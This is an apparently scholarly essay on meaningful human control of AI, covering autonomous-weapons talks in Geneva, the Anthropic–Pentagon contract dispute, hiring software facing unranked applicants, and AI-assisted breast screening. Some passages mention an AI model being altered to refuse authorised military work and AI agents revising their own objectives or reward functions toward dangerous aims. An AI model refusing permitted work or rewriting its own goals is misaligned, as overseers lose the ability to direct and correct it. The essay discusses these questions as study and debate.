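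Control over a weapon also depends on predicting what it will do. A soldier can't call back a bullet but knows where it is going. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable.

### The talks in Geneva

States negotiate about these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties decide by consensus, so any state among them can block a text.

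In September 2026 the experts agreed on a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on late changes, and negotiators cut the references to ethical considerations, predictability and explainability, among other things. The ethical reference mattered because without it the report supports human control only as a way of obeying the law, which gives no reason to object to a machine that obeys the law better than people do.

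Delegates also disagree about what control requires. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the report's wording on control and human judgement neither sets a new legal standard nor requires constant direct control.

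The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

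### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States shows that people can agree on human control and still disagree about who should have it. While negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of certain military contracts.

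Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found it "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

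Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This argument rests on accuracy, so it would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. The Pentagon was defending a kind of human control, that of officers and elected leaders over the tools they use. The judges could not have decided which side to favour just by putting human control first.

### Strict priority, side constraints and thresholds

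Defence ministries have published lists of principles for AI. The US Department of Defense, for example, wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A weapon that works more reliably when no operator can interfere with it is less governable, and the list does not settle whether reliability or governability matters more. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, object that the department's guidance leaves such conflicts to practitioners who may lack the expertise to resolve them. They want guidance to specify how to prioritise the principles in concrete cases.

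"Control comes first" can mean several things. Under strict priority, no gain in a lower value can make up for any loss in a higher one. John Rawls, who gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains, compared it to the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" whatever the later letters are. Applied to the drones, the rule is:

A ranks above B if A gives people more control, or if both give the same control and A kills fewer civilians.

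To apply the rule, the army has to judge which option gives more control and count civilian deaths, but it never has to convert one into the other. Strict priority also differs from giving control a very large weight in a weighted sum, because under any weight, saving enough lives would outweigh a given loss of control. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that if both values can vary continuously, no single score can reproduce such a ranking. Each level of control would need its own stretch of numbers, running from the least accurate weapon to the most accurate. These stretches could not overlap, and the number line does not have room for a separate stretch for every level on a continuous scale. Strict priority can therefore rank every pair of options even when no common scale could represent the ranking.

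A side constraint limits how people may pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced the term in 1974, distinguished obeying a constraint from trying to minimise breaches of it. Suppose an enemy depot holds fifty drones that hunt people without any human approval, and an army can destroy it only by releasing one such drone of its own. If the army's goal were to minimise uncontrolled killings, it should release the drone. A side constraint against uncontrolled killing forbids the release, because it limits what the army itself may do.

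A threshold gives human control priority only until the stakes are high enough. A ministry might require an operator's approval for every strike unless letting an autonomous weapon act alone would spare at least twenty civilians. Nozick left open whether his own constraints could be overridden to prevent a catastrophe.

### Dignity and answerability

The dignity argument for putting human control first starts from what a killer owes the person killed. A soldier who aims at a man can see him as a person, notice that he is trying to surrender, or decide to spare him, whereas a machine only matches sensor data to a description. On this view, letting a machine decide who dies treats people as objects of calculation, which is wrong even if fewer of them die. Battaglia adds that machines cannot take part in the practice of demanding and giving reasons by which people hold one another responsible.

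But a bomber crew at 10,000 metres doesn't see the people it kills either. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the crew at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time. The commander in option B also does this to some extent, and the difference shrinks as she narrows the area and shortens the time limit. That suggests the argument supports tight limits on where and how long a weapon may operate as much as it supports requiring a person to approve each strike.

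Recognising someone as a person does not guarantee respect, since soldiers have killed out of hatred or revenge. A mother who lives near a target would probably accept an autonomous weapon if it halved the danger to her children. Defenders of human control can fairly answer that her preference doesn't settle what the army owes the people it is aiming at. Their argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target people, who may be wounded or trying to surrender, and has almost no force against systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

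The other main argument is about who is responsible for a killing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody to fairly blame. The programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the machine's choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Under the experts' 2025 draft, states and individuals stay responsible. This may ensure that someone faces a court, but it would be unfair to convict a commander for something she could not have foreseen.

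Another clause in the same draft is a better answer to Sparrow. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander can then answer for the deaths without having approved each strike, because she either obeyed the clause and knew roughly what the weapon would do, or ignored it and did wrong by releasing the weapon. But the family of a dead lorry driver may want to know why the drone struck him, and the commander may be able to explain only why she released it. The woman whom the benefits tool refused had the same complaint, though far less was at stake.

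### Arkin's argument for more accurate weapons

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that it could be wrong not to use autonomous weapons. As Battaglia summarises his case, they could take soldiers out of danger, aim more precisely, work without fatigue or emotional stress, and follow the laws of war more consistently. The point about emotion is strong. A nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint who sees a car fail to stop has a few seconds to decide and may die if he wrongly holds fire. An army can risk losing a machine, so the machine can wait until the car is close enough to identify.

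Suppose that in every hundred strikes on the road, option A kills eight civilians and option B kills five. Armies have a duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so an army that chooses A to keep human control has to justify three additional deaths to the victims' families. Russia's delegate similarly claimed in Geneva in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

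Critics reply that machines cannot tell combatants from civilians well enough, or judge whether an attack is proportionate. The first objection concerns current technology, and tests could one day refute it. The second is harder to test, because examiners would need an agreed right answer to compare with the machine's.

Arkin also lists as an advantage that autonomous weapons let fewer soldiers cover larger areas and strike from further away. But an army with cheap, tireless weapons may well attack more often. If it makes 300 strikes under option B instead of 100 under option A, it kills fifteen civilians instead of eight, even though each strike is safer. Arkin's argument works only if total civilian deaths fall along with the error rate. If both fall, defenders of human control have to say whether control still comes first, and in what sense.

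### What strict priority would cost

Strict priority leads to a conclusion that very few people could accept. Suppose engineers can give option A's operator one more second to cancel a strike, but the change makes the drone less precise, so it kills a hundred more civilians a year. Because the extra second is a gain in control, however small, strict priority requires the change, and would require it even if the additional deaths numbered ten thousand.

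Even in less extreme cases, accuracy would hardly ever matter. If control has strict priority, accuracy only breaks ties, and two weapons rarely give people exactly the same control. A ministry that followed the rule would have to spend its whole research budget on tiny improvements in control before it spent anything on sparing civilians.

Defenders can answer that they never meant to put trivial gains in control first. They give priority to enough control for a person to understand and decide on an attack, and beyond that point the army may choose the more accurate weapon. Rawls similarly conceded that a strict order could not be exactly right in general, though it might be a useful approximation in some conditions. The defenders' reply is sensible, but it replaces strict priority with a required minimum, which works as a side constraint.

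### A limit on targeting people

The ICRC proposes such a constraint in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The proposal would ban, in all circumstances, autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and missiles. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to its ordinary route by the time the weapon strikes. For the same reason, the proposal would rule out option B if the ammunition travelled in ordinary civilian lorries.

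This avoids the problem of the extra second, because an army that stays within the limits can use whichever weapon is most accurate. But the ban holds whatever the consequences, even if attackers are about to overrun a field hospital with 300 patients, jamming has cut every link to the operators, and the only remaining defence is a gun that fires at people on its own.

People who believe in side constraints usually answer that killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing. If the patients die, the attackers have killed them. This answer doesn't help against Arkin, because the army itself kills the civilians on the road, eight of them under option A and five under option B. A better answer is that the army can also hold its fire. A ban on option B doesn't oblige anyone to choose A, and if eight deaths are too many for what the strikes achieve, the army should make neither kind of strike.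 Holding fire has a drawback too, since the ammunition then reaches the enemy's guns.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold would allow the gun at the hospital and still forbid an army from giving up control for a small gain. But setting the threshold means comparing control with lives, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. If the threshold is twenty civilians, the ministry has to explain why nineteen are too few.

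The difficulty grows when control comes in degrees. Giving up the power to approve each strike is a smaller loss than also giving up the power to recall the drone, so a reasonable ministry would set a higher threshold for giving up both, say fifty lives. If it set a threshold for every degree of control, the resulting table would in effect be an exchange rate between lives and control.

Defenders have a good reply, that setting a threshold requires a comparison but not a common unit. Saving one life in a long war would not justify handing every strike to machines, but saving a hundred thousand probably would, with a middle zone like Boot's in between. The ministry can pick a figure within that zone, as legislators pick a driving age, without claiming that twenty lives exactly equal the lost control. But the figure is then partly a matter of choice, and the ministry could not tell the families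 of nineteen people that reason required that exact number.

Whether a threshold is met also depends on how people divide up the cases. If an autonomous drone would spare ten civilians in each of ten operations, no operation reaches the threshold of twenty, and a hundred civilians die whom the drone would have spared. A commander who called the ten operations one campaign could use the drone in all of them. The ministry can prevent this by defining in advance what counts as one operation, but then that definition also helps determine when the drone may be used.

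### Why a firm rule might still be best

Another defence of a firm rule is that people may judge individual cases so unreliably that they do better by never making exceptions. This defence doesn't depend on control being the higher value. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than an operator on 50 of 1,000 occasions and more on the other 950. If commanders correctly judge which kind of occasion they face nine times out of ten, they will use the weapon on 45 of the 50 good occasions but also on 95 of the bad ones. If using it on a good occasion saves as many people as using it on a bad one kills, always requiring an operator saves more lives than letting commanders choose.

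The ICRC's reasons for seeking a ban are largely of this kind. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for example by killing the wounded or those who surrender. It also warns that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Similarly, the existing ban on blinding lasers applies even when blinding a gunner would be kinder than killing him.

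This defence needs no common measure, because it compares civilian lives with civilian lives. For the same reason, it works only if the rule leads to fewer civilian deaths than allowing exceptions would. If each right choice saved three people and each wrong one killed one, commanders who made exceptions would save 135 people and kill 95, so the rule would do harm. If they judged correctly 99 times in 100, they would use the weapon on about 50 good occasions and 10 bad ones, and the rule would do harm even if each right choice saved only as many people as each wrong one killed. Anyone who still wanted to keep the rule would have to defend it on grounds of dignity and answerability, and accept that more civilians would die.

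A firm rule is also less useful if nobody can check whether armies obey it. Inspectors can find a landmine, but a drone that needs an operator's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Investigators would need records of who approved each strike and what that person saw. In September, negotiators cut references to traceability, among others, from the experts' report, which would have supported a demand for such records.

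## Choosing between job applicants: who decides when the reasons do not

Philosophers have extended the demand for meaningful human control from weapons to surgical robots, driverless cars and software that recommends job applicants. Hiring raises a difficulty that the debate about weapons mostly leaves aside. An employer may know everything relevant about two applicants and still find that neither is better and that they are not equally good. If the employer is right, another interview won't help, but only one applicant can have the job.

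### Herbert and the software he trusted

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses an imaginary human resources executive, Herbert, who has the final say over hiring. He interviews the applicants for a post, offers it to Abigail and turns down April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible.

The panel could mean three things. Herbert is accountable if he knew enough and had enough control to deserve blame. He is answerable if he is the person who can explain and justify the decision. The decision is attributable to him if it expresses his own values, in which case the panel has also judged his character.

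Kevin Baum and colleagues changed the story by giving Herbert a decision support system, software that recommends a choice but leaves the decision to a person. The software is biased against Black women and recommends rejecting April. It gives no explanation, but it is officially accredited, so Herbert reasonably trusts it and rejects her. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is now responsible in none of the three senses, because he could not know that he was discriminating, he cannot explain the recommendation, and the rejection does not express any prejudice of his. The makers of the software may be to blame, but April has never dealt with them, and Herbert can only tell her what the software recommended.

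Software can acquire such a bias without anyone intending it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports a 2025 talk in which Chang described a hiring program that looks for CVs like those of current staff. Such a program may mark down good applicants merely because they do not resemble those staff.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole system, including the people who use the software and the rules they follow.

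Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. In Kozlovski's account, it has to identify those reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result. A driverless car that takes a passenger home for a football match should respond to her wish to be on time, her wish to arrive safely and the traffic laws.

Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does. For Herbert to meet this condition, he needs the training to notice a bad recommendation and a practical way to stop it, so the firm can't just name him as the responsible person.

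The biased software fails both conditions. It responds to April's race and sex, which are not reasons against hiring her, and nobody at the firm understands why it rejects her. Better engineering could in principle fix both faults by removing the bias and adding explanations.

### Two applicants whom the reasons do not rank

Suppose the firm has made both repairs and now needs a head of customer service. Abigail has run a similar team for eight years. April has run one for only two, but she speaks Polish and Urdu, as many of the customers do, and she designed the training course at her last firm. Herbert finds neither of them more suitable. Another six months' experience would make Abigail a slightly better applicant without putting her ahead of April, so they are not equally suitable either. Kozlovski lists hiring among the decisions where the problem would matter, though his main examples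 of unranked options are careers, responses to a mutiny, pieces of fruit and patients waiting for an organ.

Tracking runs into trouble as follows.

1. The software identifies the relevant reasons, namely Abigail's experience and April's languages and training course.
2. It weighs them. They do not favour either applicant, and they are not evenly balanced.
3. If it recommends Abigail as the better applicant, it claims a difference that the reasons do not support.
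4. If it reports a tie, six more months of experience would break the tie, and the reasons do not support that either.

Several proposals would make tracking easier, but Kozlovski argues that none of them deals with this case. Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems should respond only to considerations that really count in favour of an action, regardless of what motivates the people involved. That excludes a recruiter's dislike of April's accent, but April's languages and Abigail's experience both still count. Another proposal is to give the system a list of the considerations it may use. The list could leave out photographs and postcodes, but it would not rank the considerations that remain.

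Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would order reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her driverless car because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstacle, the car takes back control, because the rule lets an immediate wish count only if it does not conflict with a more distant reason such as safety. Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a value on such a scale requires a unit that may not exist. But a rule that puts safety before a whim needs only an order, not a unit. In hiring, the rule would have the same defect that strict priority has for weapons. If experience came before languages, an applicant with one more week of experience would beat one who spoke five more languages.

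The software could instead report that the reasons permit choosing either applicant. That report would accurately reflect the reasons, but someone would still have to make a choice that the reasons do not determine.

Tracing becomes difficult when Herbert has to explain the choice. Baum and colleagues say that an explanation should list the considerations for and against a recommendation and state how strong each is. Suppose the software recommends Abigail and cites her experience.

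1. Herbert can see that experience is a good reason, so he has some assurance that the recommendation does not rest on a bad one.
2. April's languages are also a good reason, so Abigail's experience does not explain why she should have the job instead of April.
3. The software could add that experience counted for 0.6 and languages for 0.4. But if no exact weights are correct, these figures describe the program and not the applicants.
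4. Herbert cannot justify choosing Abigail over April. He has no reason to think the choice wrong either, so he approves it.

Kozlovski thinks Herbert may still know enough to be accountable, but answerability and attributability suffer. He imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. The user asks whether creamy fruit is better than sweet fruit, learns that it isn't, and is baffled.

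Herbert would face this difficulty even without the software. If he had chosen Abigail himself, he could not have shown April that Abigail was better, because she wasn't. He could truthfully have told April that both were suitable and that he had picked Abigail, and the choice would have been his. When he relies on the software, he may not notice that there was a choice to make, because a single name with a good reason looks the same whether the other applicant was far behind or could not be ranked against the first.

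### Incompleteness, vagueness and parity

What Herbert should do depends partly on why the applicants are unranked. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, sets aside choices that are merely painful and choices in which people lack information. If Herbert has not read April's references, he should read them. The explanations here concern cases where he has read everything and the applicants are still unranked.

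According to Kozlovski, Joseph Raz attributes such cases to incompleteness. Suitability for the job depends on experience, languages and much else, but nothing fully settles how these contribute. There is no further fact about how much a language counts, so Herbert is not missing any knowledge.

John Broome attributes them to vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, explain his view with a line of churches running from the most impressive to the least. The first churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and the last are less impressive, but for some in between, it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive. Herbert could similarly imagine a line of Abigails with between zero and thirty years of experience. April is clearly more suitable than the Abigail with none and perhaps clearly less suitable than the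 one with thirty. For some Abigails in between, it is indeterminate which of the two is more suitable, just as it is indeterminate whether a man who has lost half his hair is bald.

Chang holds that the comparison succeeds and that its result is parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She starts from the point that people can compare a very good instance of one value with a very poor instance of another. In the example that Laitinen and Sahlgren retell, Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. If Michelangelo can also be compared with Mozart, but was neither more creative, less creative nor equally creative, then some other relation must hold between them.

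This argument works well against incomparability, but someone who believes in vagueness can accept that Michelangelo beats Talentlessi. Chang separates parity from vagueness by what the chooser may do. If it is vague which option is better, people may sharpen the vague word however they like, so they may as well toss a coin. She thinks they may also toss a coin if the options are incomparable or if they cannot tell what the options contain. But if the options are on a par, how they relate to each other does not permit a coin toss.

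The examples do not clearly support her. It would be shocking if Sartre's pupil tossed a coin to decide between the Free French and his mother. But Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing one to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, which are also unranked. The difference may be how much is at stake, in which case no fourth relation is needed to explain it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren think parity would be much harder for a machine to learn than the rival accounts, because it does not carry over from pair to pair. A slightly more creative Michelangelo and the real one are both on a par with Mozart, but not with each other. But the rival accounts seem to face the same difficulty. Abigail with eight years' experience and Abigail with eight and a half are both unranked against April, but not against each other, whichever account is right. Any system that recognised unranked applicants would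 have to handle such cases.

### Picking, sharpening the standard and committing

On Raz's view, Herbert may pick either applicant. Raz thinks that people usually have several rationally permissible options, none of which is required. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist can go with whichever they fancy. An employer has to be more careful, because a preference may be a prejudice. If Herbert picks Abigail because she is white, he discriminates against April even though choosing Abigail was permissible.

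If the problem is vagueness, Herbert can make the standard more precise. He might decide that "suitable" for this post means able to talk to as many customers as possible, which would make April the better applicant. He could also legitimately have chosen a meaning centred on experience, so his choice is arbitrary. For the choice to be fair, he should make it before he knows who has applied. Otherwise he can pick the applicant he likes and then adopt whichever meaning favours her.

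Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's alternative. Some reasons come from facts about the options, such as April's languages. Others come from a person's will, as when committing to a cause gives someone a reason to spend time on it. When reasons of the first kind do not settle the choice, a person can create one of the second kind by committing to an option. Cheng reports Chang's example of a woman who makes Harry the best partner for her by committing to him. If she instead drifted into living with him without committing, he would remain on a par with Tom and Dick.

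Herbert might commit the firm to serving customers in their own languages. He would then have a reason to hire April and, next year, a reason to advertise in Polish. He cannot use this power to favour a clearly worse applicant, because it applies only when the other reasons do not settle the choice. But he could just as well have committed the firm to valuing experience. Abigail may fairly ask why he didn't, and the commitment itself does not explain that.

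### A machine that stops and asks

Kozlovski (2023) argues in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that high stakes alone cannot rule out leaving a decision to a machine, since software already trades shares, decides on loans and drives cars. He thinks it matters more whether the decision has a best answer. Where there is none, people who let a machine choose give up a chance to decide what sort of person, company or society they want to be.

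Chang proposes that engineers build machines that recognise when options are on a par. At that point, in words that Wang quotes from her essay, a machine "should halt its processing and await human input". She does not want to confine machines to giving advice, because no government could enforce that worldwide and software already makes many decisions for people.

In Herbert's firm, the software would sort two hundred applications and turn down those that were clearly weaker. If one applicant were clearly best, it would select her. If Abigail and April were left, it would send Herbert both names with the reasons for each and wait for him to choose. It could use Wang's method of comparing several acceptable sets of weights to determine when to stop. This division of work is attractive because the software decides only where the reasons settle the matter, so nobody has to decide how many hours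 of staff time Herbert's control is worth.

Efficiency can still influence which choices go to a manager, because someone has to set the range of acceptable weights. Suppose the firm fills 1,000 posts a year and each choice the machine hands back takes a manager three hours. A narrow range hands back 100 choices and a wider one 400, which takes 900 more hours. A finance director will be tempted to find the narrow range more convincing. Chang could rightly answer that the right range depends on the jobs and not on managers' wages, but someone at the firm has to be willing to tell the finance director that.

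The proposal also gives people no control over cases the machine classifies as clear. The software that was biased against April would have scored her well below Abigail, and Herbert would have had no say. Even if a machine correctly rates an applicant much weaker than the rest, she may want a person to answer for the decision. A firm that adopted Chang's design would therefore still need people to check a sample of the clear rejections and hear complaints. In the European Union, Article 22 might require more.

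### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman draws a stronger conclusion from parity, that some choices are ones AI cannot and should not resolve. To show that it cannot, Goodman extends the objection against weighted sums to all machine learning. Every machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number, and single numbers cannot represent parity. Goodman infers that no such system can resolve a choice between options on a par.

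This confuses a score for the system's predictions with a score for the applicants. Engineers could show a system thousands of pairs of applicants, each labelled by experienced recruiters as "first better", "second better", "equal" or "unranked", and reward it for predicting the label. Its objective function would be the share of labels it predicted correctly, a single number that puts no value on the applicants. The system could earn full marks for reporting that Abigail and April are unranked.

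An AI tool that recognises unranked pairs would be hard to build. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that the data would have to describe pairs of options, which would make the dataset enormous. Wang doubts that ordinary people could reliably tell "unranked" from "equal" or "not sure". These obstacles are serious but practical, so Goodman's argument limits a common way of building AI rather than AI as such. Recognising that two options are unranked also doesn't settle which one to choose.

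Like Wang, Goodman doubts that machines can learn what people value just by watching them choose, because people may form a preference only in the act of choosing. This is a danger in hiring. Suppose Herbert has faced twenty unranked pairs of applicants and, without thinking about it, usually picked the one from his own university. Software trained on his record would treat that university as a mark of suitability when assessing every applicant.

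His argument that AI should not make such choices concerns the design of hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for algorithms, and many of them conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A perfectly accurate system would accept those 90 people. It would satisfy equal opportunity, which requires suitable men and suitable women to have the same chance of acceptance, but it would violate demographic parity (unrelated to Chang's parity), because 60 per cent of the men and only 30 per cent of the women would get in. To satisfy demographic parity with the same number of posts, the firm would have to take 45 of each, turning away 15 suitable men and accepting 15 unsuitable women. That would violate equal opportunity, because a suitable man's chance would fall to 75 per cent while a suitable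 woman's stayed at 100.

Goodman concludes that such definitions are on a par and that people have to commit to one of them. But the conflict shows only that the firm can't satisfy them all at once, and one may still be better for a particular purpose. Hardly anyone would accept unsuitable surgeons to equalise acceptance rates, but equal rates might be the fairer aim for a training scheme that teaches everything from the beginning. Some pairs of definitions may well be unranked for some jobs, but Goodman would have to show this case by case.

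Even if Goodman is right, AI systems could still do much of the work, because he allows them to apply a definition of fairness once people have committed to it.

### When nobody has time to answer

Wang objects that asking a person often defeats the purpose of automation. In driving, share trading, healthcare and war, for example, the moment for a decision may pass before anyone replies. Hiring is an easier case, since the choice between Abigail and April can wait for an answer. Wang also notes that people have used ordinary software to make decisions for decades without requiring it to recognise hard choices, and thinks Chang should explain why AI needs to meet a higher standard. The best reason Wang can find is that people use AI for a wider range of decisions and supervise it less closely.

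If nobody is available to decide, the machine can pick at random or make the choice itself. Wang argues that to make the choice itself, the machine would have to form a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. People do this by reconsidering their aims. Sartre's pupil might think for a week and come to see himself as someone who fights, and the choice would then no longer be hard. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in this way. Some systems can modify their own reward functions a little, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

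Predicting a person's choice is not a substitute for the person making it. Software might correctly predict that Herbert would choose April, but Cheng reports Chang's view that human and machine values diverge if the person never makes the commitment. Herbert would have gained an employee without deciding what the firm stands for, and next year he might have no reason to advertise in Polish.

Wang is unsure whether anyone should build machines that could resolve hard choices. A machine that can revise its aims may adopt dangerous ones, and people would find its decisions even harder to explain. There may also be conflicts between values that people should settle, however capable the machine is. But a machine may face urgent choices when nobody is free to answer and a random pick is unsuitable. Wang adds that randomising partly releases the chooser from accountability, because the result no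 longer depends on the chooser's state of mind. That would be a reason to prefer machines that resolve choices over machines that pick at random if it made sense to hold a machine accountable, which most philosophers doubt.

The case for such machines is weak in hiring, because a firm that has time to interview applicants also has time to ask Herbert. A language model could help him resolve the choice by giving him the best arguments for each applicant, since reading them might change his mind about what the firm needs.

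### Who may commit for Abigail and April

Chang's examples mostly involve people choosing for themselves. Someone who commits to a career or a partner is mainly deciding about her own life, and nobody else has a better right to do that. But Herbert is also deciding about Abigail's and April's lives, and neither of them has asked him to decide what matters.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that neither the designers nor the users of an autonomous machine are well placed to commit on its behalf. If the designers program it always to prefer languages to experience, it will not treat the choice between Abigail and April as hard, because its settings already determine the result. New hard choices will arise elsewhere, for instance between April and an applicant with fewer languages and much more experience. The designers may also lack the standing to decide. A meeting can adopt a policy that binds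 its members, but an outsider who rigs the voting machine beforehand exercises power without authority. Users could decide each case as it arises, as when a delivery robot gets stuck and phones its owner, but then the robot is no longer fully autonomous.

The last point is no objection in hiring, since Chang wants the machine to stop for human input. Herbert also has some authority, because his employer has given him the final say over appointments. He can commit the firm to serving customers in Polish, at least if its directors agree. But he cannot weaken April's claim to the job by committing to Abigail. That commitment explains why the firm chose Abigail, and April can accept the explanation while correctly thinking that she had as much reason as Abigail to expect the job.

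*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats the problem as political from the beginning. Chang developed her theory for a single chooser, but many people have a stake in an AI system, with different interests and different amounts of power. The paper argues that developers should not choose on everyone's behalf. They should identify where a design involves a hard choice, consult the people affected, and make public commitments about whom the system serves and how it will work. The paper also recommends that developers treat dissent as information about what is wrong with the design.

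Dobbe and colleagues connect theories of vagueness with different ways of listening to people. Someone who thinks every vague word has a hidden sharp boundary will study people's preferences to find it. Someone who thinks no boundary exists will want people to be able to refuse a system altogether. Someone who thinks a community's use of a word fixes its meaning will look for outcomes that the community accepts as equitable. Dobbe and colleagues find each approach inadequate alone, and their advice to use all three is sensible. But the link between theory and method is looser than they suggest, since a firm can let applicants refuse automated screening without holding any view about vagueness.

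Consulting customers and employees could give Herbert's firm a hiring policy with more authority than his own preferences. Customers might ask for staff who speak their languages, and employees might ask for a manager who has done the job before. But the policy would still leave some applicants unranked, as Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument about new hard choices implies. In that case, they suggest treating all the remaining options as good enough and tossing a coin, a simpler solution that they think deserves a closer look.

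A lottery is easier to justify in hiring than in choosing a career. Neither Abigail nor April has the stronger claim, so giving them the same chance is fair to both, and prejudice cannot affect a coin toss. Chang denies that two options being on a par ever permits a coin toss, but she allows that people may have other reasons for tossing one, such as saving time, and fairness to the applicants is a better reason than that. The firm would lose something, because a manager who has committed to a new colleague may do more to help her succeed than one who got her by chance.

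Herbert might also be glad not to have to choose. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good to let machines take decisions for which nobody is then responsible. This is easier to accept for a doctor who has one organ and two dying patients than for a recruiter with two good applicants. A lottery would not relieve Herbert of all responsibility, since he would still have to answer for putting Abigail and April in it. If he wanted to favour a friend who was clearly less suitable than April, he could declare the two unranked and give the friend an even chance.

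## Breast screening: redesigning the work so that less has to be given up

Herbert had two good applicants and one job, so he could only choose between them. People who run a service can sometimes change the options instead. They can redesign a tool and the work around it to serve two values at once. They can also define the values more specifically and find that the values conflict less than they seemed to. Both are forms of integration, and hospitals that screen for breast cancer have tried redesign on a large scale.

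Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each set of images, called mammograms, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A missed cancer may grow until the woman feels a lump, while a false alarm leaves a healthy woman waiting anxiously for scans and perhaps a biopsy. Double reading takes a lot of labour, and radiologists are scarce. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortfall at 30 per cent and cite a forecast of 40 per cent by 2028. A hospital that let AI do some of the reading would save labour but would apparently give up some human control.

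### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, tested one way of sharing the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the procedure described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system called Transpara gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots on the images. Radiologists were told to read the images before switching on the marks, but they could see the risk score from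 the start.

A radiologist therefore looked at every woman's images and decided whether to recall her, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The AI could neither recall a woman nor clear her. It came closest to recalling women in the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest scores, about 530 women. Radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so the AI's score set the default decision.

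The women had less say. They received information about the study in invitation letters and text messages, but the Swedish ethics authority did not require their written consent. They could opt out when they came for screening, and 172 did.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers radiologists found at screening and the number of readings this took. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

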